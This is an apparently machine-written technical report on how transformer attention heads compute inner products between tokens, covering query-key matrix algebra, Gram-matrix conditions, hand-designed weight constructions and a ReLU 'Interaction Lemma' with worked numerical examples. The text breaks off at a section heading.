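# Attention heads that compute inner products between tokens: designed weights and the circuits found in trained models

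## Attention scores as a table of inner products

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and revises those lists layer by layer. Most of its parts work on one token at a time, but attention heads compare tokens in pairs. A head gives every pair a score and copies information from one token to another in amounts that depend on the scores.

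The attention score is a bilinear form, meaning a function of two vectors that is linear in each when the other is held fixed. The best-known bilinear form is the inner product, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. A head's weights can be chosen so that its scores are the inner products of whatever data the tokens carry. Researchers have designed such heads by hand, for instance to show that a transformer can fit a regression to examples in its prompt, and have looked inside trained models for heads that do something similar. How closely the trained heads resemble the designed ones is partly an empirical question, but part of the answer follows from matrix algebra alone.

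### Token columns and the Gram matrix

Let $h_i$ be the column vector of $d$ numbers that represents token $i$ of an $n$-token prompt at some layer. We call $h_i$ a token column, and the $n$ token columns side by side form a $d \times n$ matrix $H$. Before the first layer, each token column holds an embedding, a vector that the model has learned for that token. Each layer then computes something from the columns and adds the result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Layers read from the stream through a linear map and write to it by addition, and the stream does no processing of its own. What one layer writes stays there until another layer removes it.

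The architecture does not favor any particular coordinate axes for the stream. If all the columns are rotated, and every matrix that reads from or writes to them is rotated to match, the model behaves as before. A person designing weights by hand can therefore put the data in the first few coordinates and something else in the rest, but there is no reason to expect the data in a trained model to line up with the axes.

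The example used from here on has three tokens with two numbers each:

$$x_1 = (1,0), \quad x_2 = (1,1), \quad x_3 = (0,2).$$

For the moment the token columns hold this content and nothing more, so $h_i = x_i$. The Gram matrix of a set of vectors is the table of all their pairwise inner products, $G_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j$. If $X$ is the matrix with the $x_i$ as columns, then $G = X^T X$, and here

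$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal holds the squared lengths 1, 2 and 4. The zero in the corner means that $x_1$ and $x_3$ are at right angles. Since $x_2 = x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_3$, the second row is the first row plus half the third, and the table has rank 2, the dimension of the plane containing the vectors.

Every Gram matrix is symmetric, because $x_i \cdot x_j = x_j \cdot x_i$. It is also positive semidefinite, meaning $v^T G v \geq 0$ for every vector $v$. *Deep Tensor Network* (2023) proves this in one line by noting that $v^T X^T X v$ is the squared length of $Xv$. Conversely, any symmetric positive semidefinite matrix is the Gram matrix of some set of vectors, and it determines all their lengths and angles, so the vectors are fixed up to a rotation or reflection.

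### Four matrices, two products

A head has four weight matrices. The query, key and value matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each turn a token column of length $d$ into a shorter vector of length $d_h$, the head dimension. The output matrix $W_O$ turns a vector of length $d_h$ back into one of length $d$. The score that token $i$, acting as the query, gives to token $j$, acting as the key, is the inner product of the query vector $W_Q h_i$ with the key vector $W_K h_j$:

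$$S_{ij} = (W_Q h_i)^T (W_K h_j) = h_i^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, h_j = h_i^T M h_j, \qquad M = W_Q^T W_K.$$

Call $M$ the query-key matrix. All $n^2$ scores together are

$$S = H^T M H.$$

Most implementations also divide the scores by $\sqrt{d_h}$, a constant that $M$ can absorb. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are both the 2-by-2 identity matrix, then $M = I$, and $S = G$ on the running example.

In this report, row $i$ of $S$ lists the scores of token $i$'s query against every key, and column $j$ lists the scores of every query against token $j$'s key. Papers differ on this convention, so readers need to check it in each one. *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (Becker-Kahn, 2024) and *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) stack the tokens as rows and write $X M X^T$, which gives the same table in different notation. Several other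 papers write the transpose. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) uses $K^T Q$, which is $M^T$, so its rows index keys and its columns index queries. A Gram matrix is symmetric, so transposing it leaves the raw table unchanged, but a statement about which token ends up holding a row of it still depends on the convention.

The next step turns scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which set how much token $i$ takes from token $j$.

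- Linear attention uses the raw scores, $A = S$. (O'Desky's "linear potential" is a different thing, a degenerate case in which the weights ignore the scores.)
- ReLU attention sets the negative scores to zero and keeps the others.
- Softmax attention, the usual choice in language models, exponentiates the scores and divides each row by its sum, so that a token's weights over the keys are positive and add up to one.

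Becker-Kahn's formula for softmax divides by a sum over the whole table. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition, which applies softmax to each row separately.

A small example from *Deep Tensor Network* shows how linear, ReLU and softmax attention differ. One-dimensional data with the values 1 and −1 have the Gram matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which is positive semidefinite despite its negative entries. Linear attention uses these entries unchanged, and they can't be rescaled into proportions because each row sums to zero. ReLU attention sets the negative entries to zero, which leaves the identity matrix, so each token attends only to itself. Softmax attention gives every pair a positive weight that is no longer the pair's inner product.

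Models that generate text from left to right also apply a mask that lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which discards the entries of $S$ above the diagonal. If $S$ is a Gram matrix, the mask removes only duplicates, because the entry at $(i,j)$ equals the entry at $(j,i)$. The remaining copy is always in the row of the later token.

Finally the head adds to token $i$ the vector

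$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, h_j.$$

The output-value matrix $W_O W_V$ determines what the head copies from a token and where in the residual stream it puts the copy, while $M$ (through $A$) determines which tokens it copies from. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two roles are separable. They also show that heads in the same layer add their outputs, so it is enough to study one head at a time. With linear attention, $M = I$ and $W_O W_V = I$, the second token of the example receives $1 \cdot x_1 + 2 \cdot x_2 + 2 \cdot x_3 = (3, 6)$. The inner products 1, 2 and 2 are the coefficients in this sum and do not appear separately in the result.

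Real models also have bias vectors, and they normalise each token column before passing it to a head. Elhage and colleagues leave out both, arguing that an extra coordinate that always equals 1 can replace the biases and that neighbouring weights can absorb the normalisation up to a variable scale. That scale still affects the inner products, because normalisation changes the lengths of the columns and the head therefore computes inner products of rescaled data.

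### Why only the products count

The four matrices enter the head's output only as $M$ and $W_O W_V$. It follows that $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can change together without any effect. Pick an invertible matrix $U$ of size $d_h \times d_h$, replace $W_K$ by $U W_K$ and $W_Q$ by $(U^{-1})^T W_Q$, and the two changes cancel:

$$W_Q^T U^{-1} U W_K = W_Q^T W_K = M.$$

Here is a pair of matrices that does the same work as two identities:

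$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_Q^T W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The query of $x_1$ is now $(1,-1)$ and the key of $x_2$ is $(2,1)$. Neither resembles the data, but their inner product is still $2 - 1 = 1$, which is $G_{12}$. Similarly, applying any rotation to both the query and key matrices gives an equivalent head, as noted in the exercises on writing weights by hand that Transformer Circuits Thread published as a supplement to the framework of Elhage and colleagues. The value and output matrices have the same freedom.

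Tran and colleagues restate a theorem about two attention layers that compute the same function. If all the matrices have full rank $d_h$ and no two heads in a layer share a query-key matrix, the layers can differ only by such invertible changes and by the order of their heads. Almost all weight settings meet these conditions. It is therefore better to compare a designed head with a trained one by their products, because an entry-by-entry comparison of two query matrices mostly measures an arbitrary choice of $U$.

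Rotary position encoding, now common in large models, removes much of this freedom. It rotates queries and keys by angles that grow with a token's position, so the product becomes $W_Q^T R\, W_K$, where the rotation $R$ depends on the distance between the two tokens. $U$ then cancels only if it commutes with all of these rotations. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) describes the remaining freedom as one rotation and one rescaling for each pair of head coordinates. For a head dimension of 64, that leaves 64 free parameters out of 4,096. A head with rotary encoding has a separate query-key matrix for every distance. If it computes plain inner products at distance zero, it generally compares rotated copies of the data at other distances.

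Attention scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through $M$, but models store the two factors because together they have fewer entries. In GPT-2 small, a language model with $d = 768$ and $d_h = 64$, $M$ has 589,824 entries and the two factors have 98,304 in total. The factorisation also limits the rank of $M$ to at most $d_h$, so a single head of that model can compute exact inner products only for data of up to 64 dimensions.

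### When the scores are a Gram matrix

With $M = I$, the score table $S$ is the Gram matrix of the token columns. For most other choices of $M$, $S$ is not a Gram matrix. $S$ is a Gram matrix for every input if and only if $M$ is symmetric and positive semidefinite, or equivalently if $M = A^T A$ for some matrix $A$ (in this subsection, $A$ is a fixed matrix, not the table of attention weights).

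If $M = A^T A$, then $S = (AH)^T (AH)$, which is the Gram matrix of the vectors $A h_i$. Conversely, suppose that $S$ is a Gram matrix for every choice of tokens, and that the prompt contains two arbitrary vectors $u$ and $v$. Since $S$ is symmetric, $u^T M v = v^T M u$ for all $u$ and $v$, so $M$ is symmetric. The diagonal entries of $S$ are squared lengths, so $u^T M u \geq 0$ for all $u$, and $M$ is positive semidefinite.

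The matrix $A$ determines which token features the head compares. If $A$ keeps only the first coordinate, the tokens in the running example reduce to the numbers 1, 1 and 0, and the score table has rows (1,1,0), (1,1,0) and (0,0,0). This table is the Gram matrix of those three numbers, not of the full token vectors. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) shows that queries equal to keys can produce any single positive semidefinite table whose rank does not exceed the head dimension. That result lets the query and key vectors be chosen to fit one fixed table, whereas the condition on $M$ covers one set of weights and all inputs.

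For a matrix that fails, *Power law graph attention* (2026) offers

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 10 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix in the running example has only positive entries, but its scores are not inner products. The score $x_1$ gives $x_2$ is 11, while the score $x_2$ gives $x_1$ is 2, and an inner product must be the same in both orders. A token with content $(1,-1)$ gives itself a score of −9, but the inner product of a vector with itself is its squared length, which cannot be negative. A symmetric matrix can also fail to produce inner products. The matrix with rows (0,1) and (1,0) gives $x_1$ a score of 0 with itself and 1 with $x_2$, but a vector of length zero has inner product zero with every vector.

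A general head computes the inner product of two different projections, $W_Q h_i$ for the attending token and $W_K h_j$ for the token it attends to. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, point out that a score can be read either as a dot product of query and key or as a product of the token columns themselves under the form $M$, which they describe as an "alternative metric" on the embedding space. The word "metric" is a little loose here, because a metric in the geometric sense has to be symmetric and positive definite, and ordinary training imposes neither, though they do find that some trained models come closer to symmetry than others.

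Trained heads do not meet the condition that a vector's score with itself is never negative. O'Desky examined 9,512 heads in fourteen language models and split each query-key matrix into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. In every head, the symmetric part had exactly as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so some vector would give itself a negative score. He then proved that these negative scores have little to do with training. The score of a token with itself is $(W_Q h) \cdot (W_K h)$. When the head dimension is at most half of $d$, almost any choice of weights allows a column $h$ with any chosen query and key. If the two are nonzero and opposite, the score is negative. Migliarini had earlier linked the negative eigenvalues of one GPT-2 head to the way that head suppresses its own token, but their presence alone cannot be the explanation if every head has them.

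The signs of the eigenvalues do not determine their sizes. A head could still produce scores very close to inner products on real text if its negative eigenvalues are small, or if the token columns stay clear of the directions where those eigenvalues act. O'Desky's theorem rules out an exact Gram matrix for every input, unless the weights are of a special kind that random initial values almost never have. A designer can get such weights by setting $W_Q = W_K$, because each token's query and key are then the same vector and cannot point in opposite directions.

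## Choosing the matrices so that a head delivers a row or a column

Setting $W_Q = W_K$ makes every score an inner product, but the scores exist only inside the head. Later layers receive only the weighted sum that the head adds to each token column, such as the earlier (3, 6), and the coefficients cannot be recovered from that sum. To make the inner products available to later layers, a designer has to choose values that keep the coefficients separate in the sum. The constructions below do this for linear attention.

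### Data, position and workspace coordinates

Suppose each token carries $m$ numbers of data, and split its column into three blocks:

$$h_i = \begin{pmatrix} x_i \\ p_i \\ w_i \end{pmatrix}.$$

The data coordinates hold $x_i$. The position coordinates hold a code $p_i$ that marks the token's place in the prompt. The workspace coordinates $w_i$ start at zero and receive the result.

Transformers designed for in-context regression, the task of predicting a label from example pairs in the prompt, use similar layouts. *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) stacks the input, a constant 1, the label, some auxiliary coordinates and a running prediction in each column. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (Ching, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) uses a flag instead of position codes, set to 1 for the token whose label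 the model must predict.

The query and key matrices select the data coordinates and ignore the rest:

$$W_Q = W_K = \begin{pmatrix} I_m & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = W_Q^T W_K = \begin{pmatrix} I_m & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $S_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j$ and $S = G$, whatever the position and workspace coordinates contain. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) choose $W_Q$ and $W_K$ this way for a linear head whose values carry labels. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) also obtains $S = G$, but without weights, by using the data as queries, keys and values. Its head therefore returns a mixture of the data, which hides the coefficients.

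### A whole row in one token

To keep $n$ coefficients apart, give each token a one-hot code: $p_j = e_j$, the vector of length $n$ with a 1 in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The value matrix reads the code, and the output matrix writes it into the workspace:

$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I_n & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ I_n \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & I_n & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

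(If all of the head's vectors must have the same length $d_h$, take the larger of $m$ and $n$ and pad the smaller matrices with zeros. Their products stay the same.) The workspace of token $i$ now receives

$$\sum_j G_{ij}\, e_j = (G_{i1}, G_{i2}, \dots, G_{in}),$$

which is row $i$ of the Gram matrix.

In the running example $m = 2$ and $n = 3$, so a token column has eight coordinates. The second token starts as

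$$h_2 = (1, 1 \mid 0, 1, 0 \mid 0, 0, 0),$$

and the head adds $1 \cdot e_1 + 2 \cdot e_2 + 2 \cdot e_3$ to its workspace:

$$h_2 + o_2 = (1, 1 \mid 0, 1, 0 \mid 1, 2, 2).$$

The first token receives (1, 1, 0) and the third receives (0, 2, 4) in the same pass, because the head applies the same matrices to every query. After one layer, the residual stream contains the whole Gram matrix, one row per token.

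*Characterizing the Representational Capacity of Neural Processes* (2026) states a version of this result for normalised attention. With one-hot codes in the token columns, one layer can give token $i$ the $i$-th row of the table of attention weights. Each row sums to one, so its entries are not the raw inner products, but in both cases the one-hot values put the entry for token $j$ in coordinate $j$ of the output.

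### One column spread over all the tokens

Often only one token matters as a reference, and the question is how similar every other token is to it. Then a single flag can replace the position codes. Let $f_k = 1$ for the reference token $k$ and $f_j = 0$ for the others, so that $h_i = (x_i, f_i, w_i)$ with one number of workspace. Keep $W_Q$ and $W_K$ on the data coordinates, and let the value read the flag:

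$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Token $i$ receives

$$\sum_j G_{ij} f_j = G_{ik} = x_i \cdot x_k.$$

All the other keys still have scores, but their values are zero. With the flag on the third token of the running example, the three tokens receive 0, 2 and 4, and their columns become

$$(1, 0 \mid 0 \mid 0), \qquad (1, 1 \mid 0 \mid 2), \qquad (0, 2 \mid 1 \mid 4).$$

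These are the same numbers that the row construction placed in the third token, because $G$ is symmetric and its third row equals its third column. Only their location differs, but that affects what the next layer can do with them. The feed-forward part of a transformer layer works on one token at a time, so it can find the largest of three numbers stored in the third token, but comparing numbers spread over three tokens requires another attention head. Spreading the numbers out suits calculations in which each token combines its similarity to the reference with its own data.

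When the query-key matrix is not symmetric, the row and the column also contain different numbers. For example, with the matrix whose rows are (1, 10) and (1, 1), which failed the Gram condition earlier, the row construction gives the first token (1, 11, 20). A flag on the first token instead gives the three tokens one number each: 1, 2 and 2. To collect that column in a single token, a designer can swap $W_Q$ and $W_K$. This transposes $S$, so the row construction delivers the original column.

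### Why a head can select a key but not a query

The flag picks out one key exactly. A designer might hope to pick out one query in the same way, so that only a chosen token $q$ receives $x_q \cdot x_k$ and every other token receives nothing. A linear head cannot do this in general. Regrouping the head's output shows why:

$$o_i = \sum_j (h_i^T M h_j)\, W_O W_V h_j = W_O W_V \Big( \sum_j h_j h_j^T \Big) M^T h_i.$$

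Each key column $h_j$ occurs in both the score and the value, so the head can multiply two coordinates of the same key. The column construction needs this to form the product of $f_j$ and $x_j$. Selecting a query would need the product of $f_i$ and $x_i$, but the query column $h_i$ occurs only in the score, so no choice of matrices supplies that product. Von Oswald and colleagues make the related observation that, in regression, the head's output is a linear function of the test input once they leave the test token out of the keys.

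In the running example, $x_2 = x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} x_3$, so any linear head whose queries use only the data must give the second token the first token's output plus half the third's. In the column construction, the three outputs are 0, 2 and 4, and $2 = 0 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 4$. Such a head therefore cannot give the second token a nonzero output while giving the first and third tokens zero.

Adding a flag or a position code to the query does not help. The query column consists of data and markers, which are any flags or codes that do not depend on the data. The markers contribute a sum over keys in which each token's data can multiply only itself or a constant, so any product of $x_i$ with a different token's $x_k$ must come from the data part of the query. That part passes through the same matrices for every $i$, so either all the queries receive $x_i \cdot x_k$ or none of them does.

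One way round this is to delete whole rows of the score table with a mask, if the architecture allows a mask of that shape. Another is to store the chosen token's data in separate coordinates $\tilde{x}_i$ that are zero for every other token. $W_Q$ then reads $\tilde{x}_i$ while $W_K$ reads $x_j$, so every row of scores except the chosen one is zero.

A designer can fill the separate coordinates in the input, or a feed-forward layer can do it. Ching and colleagues use the second method for data between 0 and 1. They compute $\text{ReLU}(x - 1 + f)$ for each coordinate, which equals $x$ when the flag is 1 and zero when it is 0. The same expression appears in a general "if" construction given by Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of hand-designed transformer parts, and they point out that it extends to any bounded range. The data in the running example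 go up to 2, so the expression becomes $\text{ReLU}(x - 2(1 - f))$. With the flag on the second token, the separate coordinates hold (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the score table is

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This table is not symmetric, so no head with $W_Q = W_K$ could have produced it. Another way is to use a ReLU in the attention step itself, which can isolate a single pair.

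A linear head can give a query zero output when the scores do not also have to depend on that query's data. Ching and colleagues use such a head to copy the test token's data to all the examples. Every key is a constant, every query is one minus the flag, and the values read the separate coordinates, so each example receives the test data and the test token receives nothing. The head does not need the missing product because the score is a linear function of the query's flag.

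Many designs avoid this problem because they read the model's output from only one token. Von Oswald and colleagues, for example, read the prediction from the last token, so the head's output at other tokens does no harm unless a later layer uses it.

### Width and overlapping codes

The row construction needs $m + 2n$ coordinates per token, of which $m$ hold the data, $n$ the codes and $n$ the results. GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates per token, so with 64-dimensional data the construction could handle at most 352 tokens, and nothing else would fit in the stream. The column construction needs $m + 2$ coordinates for a prompt of any length.

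Overwriting the position codes with the results would save space. In a layer that copies each label to the token before it, von Oswald and colleagues have the head cancel a token's position code and put the copied label in its place. Later layers can then no longer use the code.

Shorter codes are the other obvious economy. Suppose the codes $p_j$ are unit vectors of length $r < n$. Token $i$ then holds $w_i = \sum_j G_{ij}\, p_j$, and the natural way to read entry $k$ is to take the inner product with $p_k$:

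$$p_k \cdot w_i = G_{ik} + \sum_{j \neq k} G_{ij}\, (p_j \cdot p_k).$$

The second term is crosstalk, which arises because the codes of the other entries overlap with $p_k$. If no two codes overlap by more than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, the error is at most $\varepsilon \sum_{j \neq k} |G_{ij}|$.

The readout fails if the three example tokens have codes that lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so that any two overlap by $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. The second token's row (1, 2, 2) is then read out as (−1, 0.5, 0.5). No other readout could recover the row, because the three codes add up to zero, and so adding the same number to every entry leaves the workspace unchanged. For example, (1, 2, 2) and (0, 1, 1) produce the same workspace contents.

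Yang and colleagues describe codes that are much shorter than one-hot codes and still nearly orthogonal. Draw every coordinate at random from $\pm 1/\sqrt{r}$. To keep all overlaps among $N$ codes below $\varepsilon$, except with probability at most $1/N^c$, it is enough to take

$$r = \left\lceil \frac{12c}{\varepsilon^2} \log(2N) \right\rceil.$$

The code length grows only with the logarithm of $N$, but the constant is large. With $\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{4}$ and $c = 1$, the formula gives 1,460 coordinates for 1,000 tokens, which is more than one-hot codes need, and 2,344 for 100,000 tokens, which is far fewer. Shorter random codes may well work in practice, since the formula gives only a sufficient length.

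A more serious problem is that Yang and colleagues use these codes for a different purpose. In their lookup head, the codes are in the queries and keys, and each token retrieves the value stored at one given position. Hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest score, returns exactly that value whenever the right position scores highest, so small overlaps between codes do not matter. But a row of a Gram matrix usually has many entries of similar size, and the overlaps mix all of them into each readout.

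The size of the leak is easy to estimate. For random sign codes, each overlap has mean zero and variance $1/r$, and the overlaps of $p_k$ with the other codes are independent. The typical crosstalk is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{r} \sum_{j \neq k} G_{ij}^2}.$$

With 1,000 tokens, codes of length 250 and inner products all of about the same size, the error is about twice the entry being read. If only ten of the inner products differ much from zero, the error falls to about a fifth of their size. Short codes therefore suit rows with few large entries. For rows with many large entries, the code length $r$ has to be well above the number of tokens $n$, and one-hot codes, which have length $n$, are shorter and exact.

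Because $G$ has low rank, its rows all lie in a space of at most $m$ dimensions. But that space changes with the data in the prompt, so a fixed set of codes cannot be fitted to it in advance.

### Head dimension and splitting over several heads

Because of the rank limit on $M$, one head can compare at most $d_h$ data coordinates. If the data have more, the coordinates can be split into blocks, with each head comparing one block and all the heads using the same output-value matrix. An inner product is the sum of the inner products of its blocks, and the layer adds its heads' outputs, so the total is exact.

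In the running example, one head can compare first coordinates and another second coordinates. They give the second token

$$(1, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 2) = (1, 2, 2).$$

This split works because linear attention does not change the scores before adding them. It fails with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero. For example, the vectors (2, 1) and (1, −1) have inner product $2 - 1 = 1$, but two ReLU heads, one per coordinate, compute 2 and 0, which add up to 2. It also fails with softmax attention, which normalises within each head, so the sum of the two heads is not the softmax of the full scores. Ching and colleagues mention in passing a simple repair for ReLU attention. Since $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x) = x$, two ReLU heads can replace one linear head, which makes the split exact again but doubles the number of heads.

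In the row construction, the output-value matrix has rank $n$, so a head of dimension 64 can label only 64 keys, and the 352 tokens that would fit in GPT-2 small need six heads. Splitting the values across heads is exact under any kind of attention, because all six heads use the same full query and key matrices, and hence the same attention weights, while each writes a different part of the row. In the column construction, the output-value matrix has rank 1, so one head is enough for the values.

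### Causal masks and rotary encodings

The mask that hides later tokens, called a causal mask, has these effects on the running example, with the flag on the third token in the column construction:

| Token | Row, no mask | Row, causal mask | Column 3, no mask | Column 3, causal mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 2, 2) | (1, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 2, 4) | (0, 2, 4) | 4 | 4 |

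The last token still receives its whole row, so a designer who needs a full row puts the token of interest at the end. A column reaches only the flagged token and those after it, so the flagged token belongs at the beginning. With the flag on the first token, the tokens receive 1, 1 and 0, just as they did without the mask. Yang and colleagues also define a strict mask, which also removes each token's score with itself, the squared length on the diagonal.

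Rotary encodings affect the scores but not the values, so the codes and flags work as before and the numbers they deliver change. Let $R_i$ be the rotation for position $i$. With $W_Q = W_K$ on the data coordinates, the scores are

$$S_{ij} = (R_i x_i) \cdot (R_j x_j).$$

This is still a Gram matrix, but of data rotated by an amount that depends on position. The diagonal does not change because rotation preserves length. If each position adds a quarter turn, the second token of the example receives (−1, 2, −2) instead of (1, 2, 2).

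Real rotary encodings turn different pairs of coordinates at different speeds, so a designer can reduce the error in inner products by placing data in the slowest pairs. With the common base of 10,000 and a head dimension of 64, the slowest pair turns by about 0.00013 radians per token. Over 1,000 tokens it turns by 0.13 radians, and the error in an inner product can reach about 13 percent of the product of the two vectors' lengths. Inner products computed this way would be nearly correct over short prompts, but each pair holds only two numbers.

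Models with rotary encodings usually have no position codes in their token columns either, so the row construction needs another source for them. A causal mask and a flag can supply the information. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) constructs a softmax head in which all keys are identical and the value reads a flag that only the first token carries. The token at position $t$ attends equally to $t$ tokens, one of which has the flag, so it receives $1/t$. The feed-forward layer can then recover the position from that number.

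## Isolating the inner product of one chosen pair

A ReLU attention head can output an inner product at one token and zero at every other token. It sets negative scores to zero, so a designer only has to add a position term that makes every score except one negative. A linear head cannot do this, because no choice of its matrices multiplies a query's data by the same query's marker.

Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, made this into a general tool, the Interaction Lemma. To help explain why the error of language models falls as a power of model size and data size, they proved that transformers with ReLU attention can approximate a broad class of continuous functions of low-dimensional data. They built the approximating transformer by hand, and most of its heads are instances of the head in the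 lemma.

### Position vectors, data kernels and a large constant

Take a prompt of $n$ tokens and choose two positions $t_1$ and $t_2$, which may be the same. The lemma provides a head that writes $x_{t_1} \cdot x_{t_2}$ into the workspace of token $t_1$, provided the product is not negative, and adds zero to every other token. Each token column needs two position coordinates and a constant 1:

$$h_i = (x_i \mid w_i \mid p_i \mid 1), \qquad p_i = \Big(\cos\frac{i\pi}{2n},\ \sin\frac{i\pi}{2n}\Big).$$

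The $p_i$ are unit vectors, evenly spaced along a quarter circle. (Havrilla and Liao fix the column length at five, but the same proof works for longer columns.) The query and key matrices are

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I_m & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & CR & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} I_m & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & P & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -C \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top rows, which Havrilla and Liao call the data kernels, form the wanted product. Here they select $x_i$ and $x_j$, but a designer can use other matrices there to get other products. $R$ is the rotation that carries $p_{t_1}$ onto $p_{t_2}$, $P$ is the projection onto the line through $p_{t_2}$, and $C$ is a large positive number. The value matrix reads the constant 1, and the output matrix writes it into the workspace, so each token receives the sum of its post-ReLU scores.

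The score is

$$S_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j + C\,(R p_i) \cdot (P p_j) - C = x_i \cdot x_j + C\,(p_i \cdot p_{t_1})(p_j \cdot p_{t_2}) - C.$$

The two forms agree because $R p_i$ makes the same angle with $p_{t_2}$ as $p_i$ makes with $p_{t_1}$. For the chosen pair both brackets equal 1, the two large terms cancel, and the inner product remains. For any other pair, at least one bracket is the cosine of an angle of $\pi/2n$ or more, and the other is at most 1. No angle reaches 90 degrees, so the cosines are all positive. The position term therefore falls short of $C$ by at least

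$$C\Big(1 - \cos\frac{\pi}{2n}\Big).$$

If that exceeds the largest inner product in the table, every other score is negative and the ReLU removes it. Havrilla and Liao go through the same argument case by case, according to whether the query, the key or both are wrong. (One line of their proof gives the rotation the wrong sign, which does not affect the bound.)

The second form of the score also shows that the position part of the query-key matrix is $C\,p_{t_1} p_{t_2}^T$. The rotation and projection are one way to factor this matrix. The query could instead compute the single number $C\,p_i \cdot p_{t_1}$, and the key the number $p_j \cdot p_{t_2}$.

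### All nine scores in the running example

Suppose the second token should receive $x_2 \cdot x_3 = 2$. With three tokens, the position vectors lie at 30, 60 and 90 degrees. $R$ rotates by 30 degrees, and $P$ keeps only the second position coordinate. With $C = 30$, the inner product, the position term and the constant add up as follows.

| Query | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
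| Token 1 | 1 + 12.99 − 30 = −16.01 | 1 + 22.50 − 30 = −6.50 | 0 + 25.98 − 30 = −4.02 |
| Token 2 | 1 + 15.00 − 30 = −14.00 | 2 + 25.98 − 30 = −2.02 | 2 + 30.00 − 30 = 2.00 |
| Token 3 | 0 + 12.99 − 30 = −17.01 | 2 + 22.50 − 30 = −5.50 | 4 + 25.98 − 30 = −0.02 |

After the ReLU, the second token receives 2 and the other two receive nothing. Of the scores the ReLU sets to zero, the third token's score with itself is the closest to being positive, because it combines the largest inner product in the table with a query only one step away from the chosen one. With $C = 29$, that score would be about 0.11, so the third token would receive it.

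### Why the constant grows with the square of the length

Let $B$ be the largest inner product in the table. The head works if

$$C > \frac{B}{1 - \cos(\pi/2n)} \approx \frac{8}{\pi^2}\, n^2 B \approx 0.81\, n^2 B.$$

Adding tokens brings neighbouring position vectors closer together, and for a small angle $\theta$ between them, $1 - \cos\theta \approx \theta^2/2$. This difference is 0.134 at $n = 3$ and about 0.00012 at $n = 100$, so with $B = 4$ the constant has to exceed 32,000 at $n = 100$ and 3.2 million at $n = 1{,}000$.

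This growth also appears in the approximation theorem. For functions with bounded slope, on data of intrinsic dimension $d$ and with permitted error $\epsilon$, Havrilla and Liao use a number of tokens that grows as $\epsilon^{-d}$ and a bound on the weights that grows as $\epsilon^{-2d}$. With ten-dimensional data, halving the error multiplies the number of tokens by about a thousand and the bound on the weights by about a million.

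Large constants also reduce precision, because the inner product is the small difference between two numbers near $C$. Near 32,000, consecutive 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.002 apart, so the rounding error is small. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, they are 128 apart, and an inner product of 2 would be lost to rounding.

The $n^2$ comes from packing all the positions into two coordinates, not from ReLU attention itself. With one-hot codes, the position term is exactly $C$ for the chosen pair and zero for every other pair, so $C$ only has to exceed $B$. Short random codes, which worked badly in the row construction, also work well here. If no two codes overlap by more than $\tfrac{1}{4}$, then $C > \tfrac{4}{3} B$ is enough for the ReLU to remove the crosstalk completely. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the sufficient code length given earlier was 2,344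 coordinates. The quarter circle would need only two coordinates, but $C$ would have to be about eight billion times $B$.

### Keeping negative products

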